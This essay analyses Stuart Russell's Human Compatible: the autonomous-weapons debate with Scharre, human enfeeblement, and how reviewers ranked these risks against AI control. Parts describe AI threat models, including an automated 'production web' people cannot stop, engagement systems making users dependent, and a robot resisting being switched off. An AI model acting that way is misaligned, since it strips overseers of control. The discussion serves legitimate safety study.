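The arithmetic makes Russell's argument look stronger than it is in one way, because it applies only if all the attacks happen at once. A pilot who loses one drone can fly another. A thousand pilots who each fly ten a day will launch 10,000 a day, so piloted drones can also kill on a very large scale if a war lasts long enough. Autonomy matters most in a sudden attack, before the victims have time to adapt. Autonomy also removes the radio link to the pilot, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023)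 lists jamming and the need for operators as limits on remote-controlled weapons that autonomous ones could overcome.

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda gives some support to the idea that the need for labour limits mass killing, as it limited the Stasi. The killers used mostly machetes and other simple weapons, and by one well-known estimate about 200,000 people took part. If the organisers could have bought autonomous weapons, they would not have needed to recruit those people.

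Russell also thinks that attackers will prefer these weapons to nuclear ones because they can choose their victims. A swarm could leave a city's buildings intact and kill only people who might resist an occupation, members of an ethnic group, or followers of a religion who wear some visible sign of it. The weapons would probably be less selective than Russell suggests. In a city of 100,000 people, 10,000 of whom belong to the targeted group, a weapon that classifies nine people in ten correctly would pick out 9,000 members of the group and 9,000 of the other 90,000 inhabitants. It would kill more people than the attacker intended, and half of them would be outside the targeted group.

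His last comparison is with the nuclear threshold. States have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, often by sheer luck, and everyone would know if one of them did. With autonomous weapons, casualties could climb from a hundred to a thousand to a hundred thousand without an obvious moment for the rest of the world to step in. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) finds a strong case for counting fully autonomous armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction. But the missing threshold makes that label awkward to apply, because a treaty would have to draw a line somewhere between one small drone, which is plainly not a weapon of mass destruction, and a million of them, which plainly are.

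Russell denies that autonomous weapons are the main threat to human survival. He says they need not be very intelligent, and that a self-driving car is probably smarter. Superintelligent machines in conflict with humanity could use them as physical extensions of a global control system, but the danger would then come from the superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, connects autonomous weapons more closely to human survival. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay that sets out its position, treats the weapons as an early test of whether states can avoid an arms race over AI.

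### Slaughterbots

Russell had tried ordinary argument first. He addressed the UN's weapons talks in Geneva in 2015 and was very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British. That July he and his allies said in an open letter, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2015), that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and called for a ban on offensive ones. By his later count, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it. In August 2017 more than 100 heads of robotics and AI companies sent the UN their own warning. Scharre responded to it the following month in *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*.

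Around this time a very senior Pentagon official told Russell that his experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer system in the Terminator films. Russell had never said they would, and he decided that a film might explain the real worry better. He wrote a one-page outline, and the production company, Space Digital, replaced most of it. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film. All the drones in it are computer-generated.

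*Slaughterbots* runs for just under eight minutes and went online on 12 November 2017. The next day, governments opened a week of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, with more than 70 states expected (Cobb, 2017, *The serious stuff*), and the campaigners premiered the film there. It begins with a product launch, where the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, dodges a hand and kills a dummy. He boasts that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order can kill half a city. Unknown attackers then get hold of the drones and murder members of the US Congress, and later student activists in several countries. Russell appears at the end and says that the film shows the results of combining and miniaturising technologies "that we already have". He says that AI could do enormous good, even in defence, but that letting machines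 choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom.

The film had more than two million views by late December. Russell recalls that many of his AI colleagues thought the film's product launch was real, and that the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Picture editors gradually began using stills from the film instead of images of Terminators, which had been one of Russell's aims. The campaign continued in July 2018 with a pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Slashdot's *Killer Robots Would Be 'Dangerously Destabilizing' Force in the World* lists Russell among the pledge's 2,460 individual signatories. A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021. It showed new fictional attacks on civilians and repeated the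 call for the UN to ban weapons that target people.

A story like this can make a mechanism clear and show that a sequence of events is coherent. Human beings choose the victims throughout the film, which makes it clear that Russell is not worried about conscious robots. But whether defences work and whether terrorists can buy the weapon are choices made in the script, so the film is no evidence on either point. When Crowder asked whether the drones were really unstoppable, as the company head in the film claims, Russell answered that of course the company head would say that. The table above suggests how much the cost of an attack depends on this claim. If $25 million buys the destruction of half a city when nothing stops the drones, a defence that stops 99.9 per cent of them raises the price to $25 billion.

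### Scharre's objections and Russell's answers

Scharre, who worked at CNAS, called the film great propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (IEEE Spectrum, 22 December 2017). He said the plot rests on four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018): that governments will mass-produce small killer drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

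The film's plot depends on four assumptions, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, all four would hold one time in sixteen. The book's argument depends on fewer assumptions. A government that massacres part of its own population with autonomous weapons needs only mass production and weak defences, and on the same invented odds both would hold one time in four. Scharre's points about terrorists don't apply to that case.

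In January 2018 Russell replied in the same magazine, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. On mass production, they maintained that autonomous weapons can become scalable weapons of mass destruction. Russell had already told Crowder that this would happen automatically, without any government having to intend it, because the weapons' owner can launch as many as he wants. That is a good argument about what a large stock of such weapons could do, but it doesn't explain why an army would buy the stock, which was Scharre's doubt. Armies have since bought huge numbers of small drones, mostly for human pilots, which makes the quantities seem less far-fetched than they did in 2017.

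Scharre was most scornful about defences. Every military technology has a countermeasure, he wrote, and the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, fry, hack and ensnare small drones. He said chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. Where the film's larger drones blast a hole in a wall for the smaller ones, he proposed another layer of defence behind it. The January reply did not accept that such measures made a mass attack implausible. In the interview, published a little over two weeks before Scharre's article, Russell had said he knew of no effective countermeasure. He said that the US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, that engineers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses, and that defensive swarms would have to be waiting almost everywhere somebody might attack.

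Chicken wire can protect a building whose occupants expect an attack, but it is less help to people in the street, although they can go indoors. In the forum discussion *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a critic of the ban campaign points out that small drones soon run out of energy, and that a population under threat would put light coverings over pavements and carry helmets, umbrellas or cricket bats. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, fears that slaughterbots are coming. He wants governments to fund research on defences now, and warns that they can't deploy classified military systems across cities. Scharre's own institute has since become more worried. CNAS (2025) recommends layered defences, as he did, but finds that the Pentagon tests its prototype defences against unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which creates false confidence. Countermeasures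 exist, but it isn't safe to assume that they would stop 99 per cent of a swarm.

Scharre worries about terrorists more than his mockery of the film suggests. He wrote that nothing can keep the technology for crude autonomous weapons out of their hands, just as nothing stops them from driving cars into crowds. In a second article, in February 2018, he listed recent attacks, including one in which 13 homemade drones flew at a Russian air base in Syria. DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, reproduces his forecast that such attacks would become larger and more autonomous and eventually use swarming. He still thought such groups were unlikely to achieve mass destruction. Russell had made a similar point to Crowder, arguing that someone making only a few dozen drones may as well pilot them, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for tens of thousands. Both men therefore expect small attacks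 that no treaty can prevent, but think a huge one would need industrial production.

Scharre and Russell drew opposite conclusions about a treaty. Scharre argued that a ban wouldn't stop terrorists from making crude weapons at home, and might not cover the drones in the film, which are fairly good at distinguishing between people. Russell and his co-authors replied that his claim was inconsistent with the historical record, and that expecting an unregulated arms race to make people safer was wishful thinking.

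Chemical weapons are Russell's favourite precedent. He told Crowder that recipes for them are easy to find, yet nobody mass-produces them because of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and other countries responded severely when Syria used small amounts. Chemical companies have to check who their customers are and report large orders, and Russell wants drone makers to do the same. He admits that the treaty on biological weapons is weaker because it lacks such checks, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after signing it. Autonomous weapons could be harder to police than chemical or biological ones, since a manufacturer can openly sell a piloted drone that its owner then makes autonomous by changing the software, and factory inspectors would see no difference in the drone itself.

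Scharre ended the exchange amicably. In the February article, which CNAS (2018) also excerpted, he wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how it will play out. He attributed this as much to sociology, politics and human institutions as to science and engineering.

### Precision and existing law

Other opponents of a ban think that autonomous weapons could save lives. American and British delegates have told the UN talks that identifying targets automatically could make attacks more precise and so reduce the risk to civilians. If they are right, a ban would lead to more deaths. Kevin Jon Heller's *The Fetishization of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) makes a careful version of this argument. Heller wants to judge the weapons by their results, and would require any state that wants to use one to show that it does at least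 as well as a human soldier.

Russell calls the protection of civilians perhaps the most serious argument in favour of autonomous weapons, but he replies that this argument assumes armies will use them just as they use piloted drones. To take invented numbers, if an army carries out 1,000 piloted strikes and kills an average of 0.4 civilians per strike, 400 civilians die. If autonomous weapons halve the rate to 0.2 but are so cheap and safe for the attacker that the army carries out 5,000 strikes, 1,000 civilians die. A test of the weapon alone would show an improvement, so Heller's burden of proof would have to cover the whole pattern of use, which no state can demonstrate before the war has happened.

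Autonomous weapons may make strikes more common. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that soldiers' deaths create a political barrier to war, which automation lowers. Supporters of the weapons see it as a benefit that robots would be destroyed instead of soldiers. Russell replies that if wars could be decided without human deaths, countries could settle them by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when the death and destruction become unbearable to one side or both. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre similarly said that people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end. He also worried about "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict faster than anyone can stop them, much as trading programs have crashed stock markets.

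Some argue that the rules of war already cover autonomous weapons, because they forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* objects that when an algorithm chooses the target, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a war crime. Defenders of existing law answer that the people who launched the weapon acted with either criminal intent or criminal negligence, both of which the law covers. This is a fair answer if a commander sent out a weapon that he knew to be unreliable. It works less well if he tested the weapon properly and it failed in a way nobody had foreseen, because then he Had no criminal intent and was not negligent. *Warfare* (2026) takes a middle position, favouring regulation with reasonable limits on how armies use the weapons because some states will not accept a ban.

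Robert Marks, the engineer who wrote the Mind Matters article, rejects treaties more broadly. He argues that only honourable countries keep agreements, so free countries need better technology than their enemies. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* also assumes that countries distrust each other, but it supports a ban. It argues that if no country dares to let its enemies have a monopoly, all of them will race to build the weapons, and that race will matter much more than whether one machine is more accurate than one soldier.

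Russell gives little weight to accuracy as an argument for or against autonomous weapons. He now thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by starting with the danger of robots accidentally shooting civilians, such as children with toy guns, because a government can respond by building a better robot. Better robots don't answer the argument from scale, and may strengthen it.

### A ban on small weapons only

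Russell has kept campaigning for a ban since the book came out. He gave the second of his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures on AI in warfare, and in a 2023 comment in Nature he argued that the war in Ukraine showed why the world must enact a ban. He had told Crowder in December 2017 that the odds of a ban within ten years were less than even, and that states might agree to something weaker, such as a ban on antipersonnel weapons that did not cover submarines or aerial combat.

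The 2022 essay describes a compromise of this kind. In late 2019 Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. After some fruitless debate, they considered a treaty that would ban small antipersonnel weapons by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 was a precedent. It banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that burst inside the body. Russell says this ban still roughly holds.

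The compromise follows closely from the argument about scale. It would rule out cheap swarms but leave the great powers their autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft, which are too expensive to buy by the million. Inspectors can also weigh a drone, but they can't tell by looking at it whether its software needs a pilot. Russell thinks such a treaty would be better than nothing but far from ideal. Manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons, and a black market would probably develop. States would also have accepted in practice that machines above the minimum weight may decide whom to kill.

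## What the book argues about human dependence on machines

The last danger in *Human Compatible* is that people come to depend too much on machines, which could happen even if nobody misused the machines and they worked as intended. Russell begins his argument in chapter 10 with the fact that people's knowledge is lost when they die. More than 100 billion people have lived, and he estimates that they have spent about a trillion years in total learning and teaching, or ten years each. This was necessary because a civilisation ends if the next generation doesn't learn how to run it. Writing knowledge down is not enough, because people still have to learn it before they can use it.

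Machines are different because they can act on knowledge as well as store it. The manual for a water treatment plant is useless in a town where nobody understands it, but a machine with the same knowledge can run the plant. Once machines can run everything, people will no longer need to learn how, and Russell fears that they will stop learning. He thinks this would be very hard to reverse and that a trillion years of cumulative human learning would, in a real sense, be lost. He compares people in that situation to passengers on an endless cruise on a ship run by machines.

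Two steps in this argument need more support than Russell gives them. The first is that people will stop learning things they have no practical need for. People already learn plenty of such things, including chess, which they still study although computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997. But few people study sewage treatment for fun, and a civilisation depends on a great deal of knowledge like that. The second step is that the loss would be hard to reverse, which is not obvious if the machines still had the knowledge and could teach it. The difficulty would be finding people with a reason to start and enough understanding to know what to ask.

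### Forster and WALL-E

Russell illustrates the outcome with two works of fiction. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", people live underground, each alone in a hexagonal cell, and the Machine supplies everything they need. Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops* contrasts Vashti, who is content with this life, with her son Kuno, who longs for sunlight and grass. Russell admires how much Forster foresaw, including something like the internet, video calls and online courses.

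The way the Machine breaks down matters more to Russell's argument. People gradually lose the engineering knowledge to maintain it and recite rituals instead. *Is Artificial Intelligence and its impact on humankind inevitable?* quotes a passage from the story in which they get used to the faults. The artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bathwater begins to stink and the poetry machine produces defective rhymes. People complain bitterly about each fault at first, then put up with it and forget about it. Eventually the Machine stops, and they die.

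The ship in the film *WALL-E* (2008) still looks after its passengers after centuries in space, and they have become too fat to move around without hover-chairs. Quillette's *Robots, Rats and Hoverchairs* (2023) attributes this partly to low gravity and partly to having nothing to do.

The people in Forster's story die because they can't repair the Machine. A machine that repaired itself would remove this danger. Russell's cruise ship sails for ever, so he must mainly be worried about what its passengers become, as in *WALL-E*. It is harder to show that this is a harm, because the passengers are comfortable and might well say they are happy.

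The film also fits his argument less well than he suggests. The passengers finally choose to return to Earth and repair it, so their loss is reversible. Until then, the ship's autopilot keeps them in space because it is still obeying a secret, centuries-old order never to go back. In Russell's terms, the autopilot is a standard-model machine with a fixed objective. Enfeeblement makes the control problem worse here, because the captain can barely stand and has to struggle to his feet to switch the autopilot off.

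### Everest by helicopter, and the pyramid

In chapter 4, Russell gives a reason to think that comfort is not enough. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would largely free people from work. He distinguished people who always strive for something later from people who can enjoy things directly, and he expected striving to die out because he thought it was only a habit. Russell suggests that striving may instead be part of being human. Lasting enjoyment, he argues, comes from having a purpose and pursuing it against obstacles, which is why climbing Everest differs from being dropped on the summit by a helicopter. If he is right, the passengers on the cruise ship are missing something even when every machine works. But he admits that the science of happiness and fulfilment is very weak.

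The chapter ends by describing how airlines have handed more of their work to computers. Airlines first used computers to help draw up flight schedules, then let them allocate crews, book seats and manage routine maintenance. Now computers are also taking over rerouting planes and rebooking passengers when something goes wrong. This is good for passengers and profits, but managers may end up supplying information and fixing bugs for a system that none of them understands in depth. Russell cites a computer fault on 3 April 2018 that delayed or cancelled about 15,000 flights in Europe.

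His other example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. Russell says the only solution was to shut down the exchange. In fact, the recovery began after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading in Chicago. His point about understanding still mostly holds, because the pause worked before anybody knew what had happened.

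Russell compares technology to a pyramid that has gradually raised people off the ground. He describes a worker in an online retailer's warehouse as "partly buried in the pyramid". Robots bring her storage bins, and she gets more done than her predecessors, but algorithms decide where she stands and which items she picks. In chapter 10 he blames dependence on "myopic, lazy humans", but that doesn't fit this worker, who isn't lazy and whose employer chose the system.

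### Why nobody learns

Russell calls the decision to stop learning a tragedy of the commons. The term usually describes a shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding another cow. With learning, the problem is that too few people contribute, rather than that they use something up, but private and common interests conflict in the same way.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A community has 10,001 people. Learning how some vital system works costs a person 10 in time and effort, and she gets 4 back. Each of the 10,000 others gains 0.01, because there is now one more person who can notice the machine's mistakes or take over in an emergency. Her learning is therefore worth

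4 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 104

to the community, or 94 after subtracting the cost. But she pays the whole cost and receives only 4.

| | Nobody else learns | All the others learn |
|---|---|---|
| She learns | −6 | 94 |
| She doesn't learn | 0 | 100 |

Whatever the others do, she is better off by 6 if she doesn't learn. Everyone else is in the same position, so nobody learns, and they all end up with 0 when they could each have had 94.

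Before machines did the job, the skill would have earned her a living. If her own return from learning it was 15, she learned it for her own benefit, and the others gained as a by-product. A machine that does the job more cheaply reduces her return to 4, although the community's need for people who understand the system may be as great as ever.

The tragedy disappears if some of the numbers change. She will learn anyway if she enjoys the subject enough to raise her return above 10, or if good teaching reduces the cost below 4. The community could also pay her a subsidy of just over 6, which would cost each of the others a little over 0.0006 for a benefit of 0.01. Governments do something similar when they provide free, compulsory schooling. So the tragedy also requires that people fail to notice the benefit or fail to agree to pay for it.

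The most important number is the benefit of 0.01 per person, and Russell doesn't estimate anything like it. It would be zero if the machines never needed checking and nobody wanted to take over from them. Learning would then mean giving up 10 to get back 4, and the community would lose nothing when people stopped. But in a community of this size, any benefit above 0.0006 per person makes learning worthwhile.

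The example also assumes that every learner adds the same amount. If fifty engineers can keep the water running, the fifty-first adds very little, and the community needs to pay only fifty. Other abilities may be useless until many people have them. If it takes 2,000 people to run the town without its machines, the first person to learn adds nothing, and the community would have to train 2,000 at once, perhaps without any human teachers. This second case supports Russell's claim that the loss would be hard to reverse, whereas if each learner always added 0.01, the community could start again at any time by paying one person.

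### Why deferential machines don't solve this

Well-designed machines may advise people against becoming dependent on them, and Russell thinks they may even insist that people stay responsible for their own wellbeing. But people may overrule the machines.

In the off-switch game, Robbie defers because Harriet knows better than it does what a plan is worth to her. Her knowledge doesn't help in the commons example, because she is right that learning would leave her worse off by 6. A robot that counted everybody's preferences, as Russell proposes, would include the gain to the other 10,000 and urge her to study. If she ordered it to do the job for her anyway, it could obey, and the community would lose the 94, or it could refuse and resist being switched off, and she would no longer be in control. Russell doubts that machines will treat people like children for ever, because children can't switch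 off their parents.

He partly answers this problem in a note to chapter 7. A person can care whether she achieves something by herself, as well as what the result is. Suppose a climber wants to reach the summit but can't do it alone, and would rather stay at base camp than have a machine carry her up. A machine that acts on her preferences should leave her there. Designers therefore don't need a separate rule against excessive help, as long as the machine can learn what each person wants to do unaided.

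This protects people who already value doing things for themselves, but not those who would rather take the helicopter, who are the people Russell worries about in chapter 10. In the note, he also makes an awkward exception: the machine might help if the climber could never detect it. He adds that she may have preferences about undetectable help too. If she doesn't, she could go through life believing she had skills she had never learned, and she would have no reason to practise them.

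### A Spartan remedy

Russell proposes a cultural solution because a better machine won't solve the problem. He wants a movement that would make people value autonomy, agency and ability over self-indulgence and dependency, and he compares it to a modern version of ancient Sparta's military ethos. He says this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, and that superintelligent machines might have to help design and carry out the solution.

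At the end of chapter 9, Russell considers using machines to make people more altruistic and less envious. He finds the idea tempting but warns that deliberate preference engineering on a global scale carries risks, and writes, "We should proceed with extreme caution." He doesn't strictly contradict himself in chapter 10, since he urges caution rather than a ban. But the processes of change he favours in chapter 9, such as travel, have no direction fixed in advance, while the movement in chapter 10 has one from the start. He also criticises "nudges", small changes to how people encounter a choice, for assuming that everybody shares one idea of a better life, and a Spartan programme would assume much more than that.

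Using machines to persuade people to become more independent would bring back the danger Russell sees in social media feeds, where algorithms change what people want. The goal would be better, but people would still have depended on a machine to become independent.

One way to reduce the tension is to let people bind themselves in advance. In chapter 9 Russell retells the legend of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing and had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. A generation that still valued its skills could similarly require its doctors and engineers to keep practising without machines. This respects what people want now without manipulating them. It works less well for their grandchildren, who never agreed to the requirement.

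Sparta is a strange model for independence. Its citizens were tough and trained for war from childhood, but they depended for food on the helots, a subject population that outnumbered them. After Thebes freed the helots of Messenia in 369 BC, Sparta never recovered its former power. A culture that prized difficult achievements could likewise produce excellent athletes and musicians who don't understand how their electricity works.

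### Old tools, new skills and lost power

People have lost skills to tools for thousands of years. Hardly anyone can light a fire by rubbing sticks together or navigate by the stars, and few people would give up matches and maps to get those skills back. By this reasoning, AI is one more tool, and the worry that people will lose skills to it is as old as Plato's complaint that writing would weaken memory.

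*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reply. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left the more complex ones to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to understand which sum to do and why. AI can increasingly do both. The history of tools is therefore reassuring only while there are still tasks for people to move on to.

If machines can do new kinds of work too, new skills have the same incentive problem as old ones. This answers a related objection, that people will use the time they save to learn something else, as the children of farmers became engineers and nurses. They probably will learn many things for pleasure. But people may even stop learning work skills before the machines are ready. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment" and say that firms and workers who expect automation spend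 less on training, which makes the automation more necessary. Russell had described a case in chapter 4, where he says that few young Americans wanted to become truck drivers because they expected trucks to drive themselves. The resulting shortage of drivers gave companies another reason to automate.

The strongest objection to Russell's argument is that losing a skill is different from losing power. Most airline passengers can't fly a plane, and most patients can't perform surgery, but they still choose where to go and whether to have the operation. If machines remain obedient, people who know very little might still get whatever they ask for.

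The passenger and the patient keep their power partly because they can turn to another pilot or surgeon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation without such an alternative. The organisation may still have the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off, but be unable to use them because too much would stop working. The paper proposes testing whether people can still reverse the delegation in practice. Organisations can make this easier by keeping independent backup systems and human experts, and by rehearsing the handover to them.

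This reply preserves part of Russell's argument but weakens his case for a Spartan culture. No society has ever had everyone learn everything. A society needs only some people who can run or check its essential systems, and it needs to know that they can. A well-paid reserve of specialists would be much easier to create than a new global culture, although everyone else would then depend on the specialists.

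### Gradual disempowerment and other successors

Later writers mostly don't blame enfeeblement on individual laziness. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards from AI, and also refers to *WALL-E*. It describes organisations handing control to AI systems to keep up with a faster world. People become economically irrelevant and find it hard to get back into industries that have automated, so they have little reason to learn. In Russell's version, people give up learning because machines make it unnecessary, whereas here employers have already replaced them, so a love of learning would not restore their position. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) adds that AI systems could make the world more complex while people become less capable, so even someone who knew as much as today's engineers might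 be unable to keep control.

Russell had used one human and one machine as a model for humanity and all its machines. In *TASRA* (2023), he and his Berkeley colleague Andrew Critch say that this model is not enough. They again use the phrase "tragedy of the commons", but now apply it to harm from AI systems that many people create and for which nobody in particular is responsible.

In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, managers use software that turns out to be able to do almost all of their own work. Companies that keep human workers fall behind and close. At first life improves nearly everywhere, and many of the workers who lose their jobs get enough money to retire. Then automated firms in construction, utilities, freight and other industries begin to supply one another and no longer need anyone else. By the time people are sure that this "production web" is harming them, they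 depend on it for their basic needs and can't stop it. It uses up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up having to protect the trees.

In Russell's 2019 image of the cruise ship, machines look after people for ever, whereas the production web may kill them. TASRA, Russell's 2023 paper with Andrew Critch, also describes a more direct route from a bad objective to dependence, which it calls racketeering. A system that learns to maximise engagement might create new problems for its users, or make them less capable, so that they rely on it more. The well-designed machine in chapter 10 advises people to stay independent, but this system's objective rewards making them dependent. Because this is an ordinary case of misalignment, it is the kind of enfeeblement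 that Russell's technical proposals could do most to prevent.

Kulveit and colleagues change the argument most, because their version doesn't require people to lose any skills. They claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well mainly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumers, who get most of their money from work, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces people in all these roles, institutions will no longer have that reason to serve them. States that live on oil revenue already show some of this, because they depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

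In the milder version, people remain rich but have little influence over what happens. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system does what its operator asks. Russell's cultural remedy would do little to prevent this, because a country's government and companies might still need nothing from its people, however skilled and self-reliant they were. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

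One reply is that people can keep power through ownership, as retired shareholders do, but Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another is that if everyone had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, people would see the danger early and vote to stop it. This objection is serious because the argument allows that individual machines may be well aligned. But good advice doesn't solve the commons problem for a company or country that expects to lose to its rivals if it slows down alone.

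*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could fail, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations and stable governments. If unemployment or political conflict disrupted these early enough, progress might stall while people still had influence. But disruption might also come too late, or might hurt people more than it hurt the machines.

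Other later works disagree with Russell about what people would lose. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes hypothetical "happy slaves" who let an AI system decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, because making decisions is tiring. They could know as much as their grandparents did and yet no longer run their own lives. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, people who face automated decisions about jobs, loans or medical care also lose the human officials who might once have spoken up for them. This can happen even to people who have never delegated their own decisions to AI.

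In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the philosopher Rousse (2026) calls Russell's cultural remedy a helpful start but thinks it misidentifies what is most at risk. For Rousse, that is people's capacity to care about anything. He treats caring as a set of skills that need practice, such as putting a vague worry into words or committing to a project without knowing how it will turn out. Someone who lets AI write all her difficult letters may never work out what she thinks. Rousse also discusses the writer Brian Christian, who attributes enfeeblement to bad caregiving, in which machines spoil people by giving them what they want at the moment instead of what is good for them.

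This fills a gap in Russell's argument. In the commons example, a person who cares enough about a subject gets more than 10 back from learning it, so she learns it even though a machine could do the work. If that motive disappeared too, only subsidies and compulsion would be left to get people to learn. Rousse offers no evidence of how quickly people lose the capacity to care, although researchers have begun to measure the loss of more ordinary skills. He wants designers to build systems that support these abilities instead of just catering to users, which would mean leaving users with work that a competitor would do for them.

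## How reviewers weighed these risks against the control problem

Most reviewers liked the writing in *Human Compatible* but disagreed about which of its dangers mattered. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, treated the misuse of AI as central to the book in a Nature review excerpted on Book Marks. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander guessed on Slate Star Codex that Russell meant the misuse chapter to be irrelevant. Ian Sample in the Guardian and the psychotherapist Mark Vernon in the Church Times both saw enfeeblement as the main danger.

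Several other reviewers wrote mainly about control, including Steven Poole in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* (2019), Group Captain Emma Keith in the Royal Air Force's journal, and the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Alex Turner, the latter in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* (2019). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected Russell's case about control in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), and the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, that the problem could wait. Kanta Dihal, in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020), wanted more about the harm AI already does. John Gilbey in Times Higher Education and a short notice in Library Journal both mentioned several of the other dangers.

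| Reviewer | Outlet and date | Themes besides control | Ranking against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Nature, October 2019 | Misuse | Misuse first; rejects the superintelligence argument |
| Sample | Guardian, October 2019 | Enfeeblement | Finds the book convincing; enfeeblement is the danger |
| Shah | Alignment Newsletter, October 2019 | All three, in one paragraph | Control first |
| Turner | LessWrong, October 2019 | None | Control only |
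| Poole | Spectator, October 2019 | Mental security, in passing | Control first |
| Mitchell | New York Times, October 2019 | None | Rejects the control argument and ranks nothing above it |
| Vernon | Church Times, November 2019 | Enfeeblement | Enfeeblement first |
| Gilbey | Times Higher Education, December 2019 | All three | Control first, ending on enfeeblement |
| Library Journal | 2019 | Surveillance, weapons | Early signs of the control problem |
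| Alexander | Slate Star Codex, January 2020 | Misuse; drones in one word | Control first; disputes much of the misuse chapter |
| Dihal | Physics Today, February 2020 | Misuse | Present harms first |
| Hanson | Overcoming Bias, 2020 | Misuse, weapons | Control is the main subject; the rest are "minor disagreements" |
| Keith | Air and Space Power Review, vol. 25 | Social media | Control first |

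Thirteen reviews are a small sample, and nearly all of them are British or American. Their length ranges from a paragraph and a verdict in Library Journal to several thousand words by Alexander. A reviewer with 300 words may have had to pick one theme, so not mentioning the others is weak evidence that the reviewer thought them unimportant.

Some of the reviewers also had ties to Russell or his subject. Turner had spent two summers at Russell's research centre, and Shah was a graduate student there. Russell quotes Alexander approvingly in the book. Mitchell adapted her essay partly from her own book on AI, and it is more an argument with Russell than a review. All thirteen judged the 2019 text, which did not include the afterword to the British reissue that Russell's centre announced in *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023).

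### Leslie, Dihal and the harms of today

Leslie praises Russell's discussion of misuse as incisive and calls the book a major stride, especially for its emphasis on ethics, but he is scathing about the rest. He thinks Russell's definition of intelligence reduces it to choosing effective means. He sees no intelligence in one of Russell's examples, a machine that is given the task of making the oceans less acidic and does so by a method that asphyxiates humanity.

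This is partly a dispute about a word, because people would still suffocate if the machine were called "effective", as Leslie might prefer. Mitchell's objection is about the nature of intelligence. She thinks emotions, common sense and social judgement are inseparable parts of general intelligence, so a generally intelligent machine would develop values along with its other abilities, and these values would restrain it. She admits that she can't prove this.

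Even if Mitchell is right, her argument hardly addresses the dangers in chapter 4. Stasi officers had common sense, emotions and social judgement, and used them to destroy people's lives. Machines that developed the same traits might avoid Midas's mistake and still help the secret police. Her argument therefore gives her no reason to ignore misuse, but she doesn't mention it in her essay.

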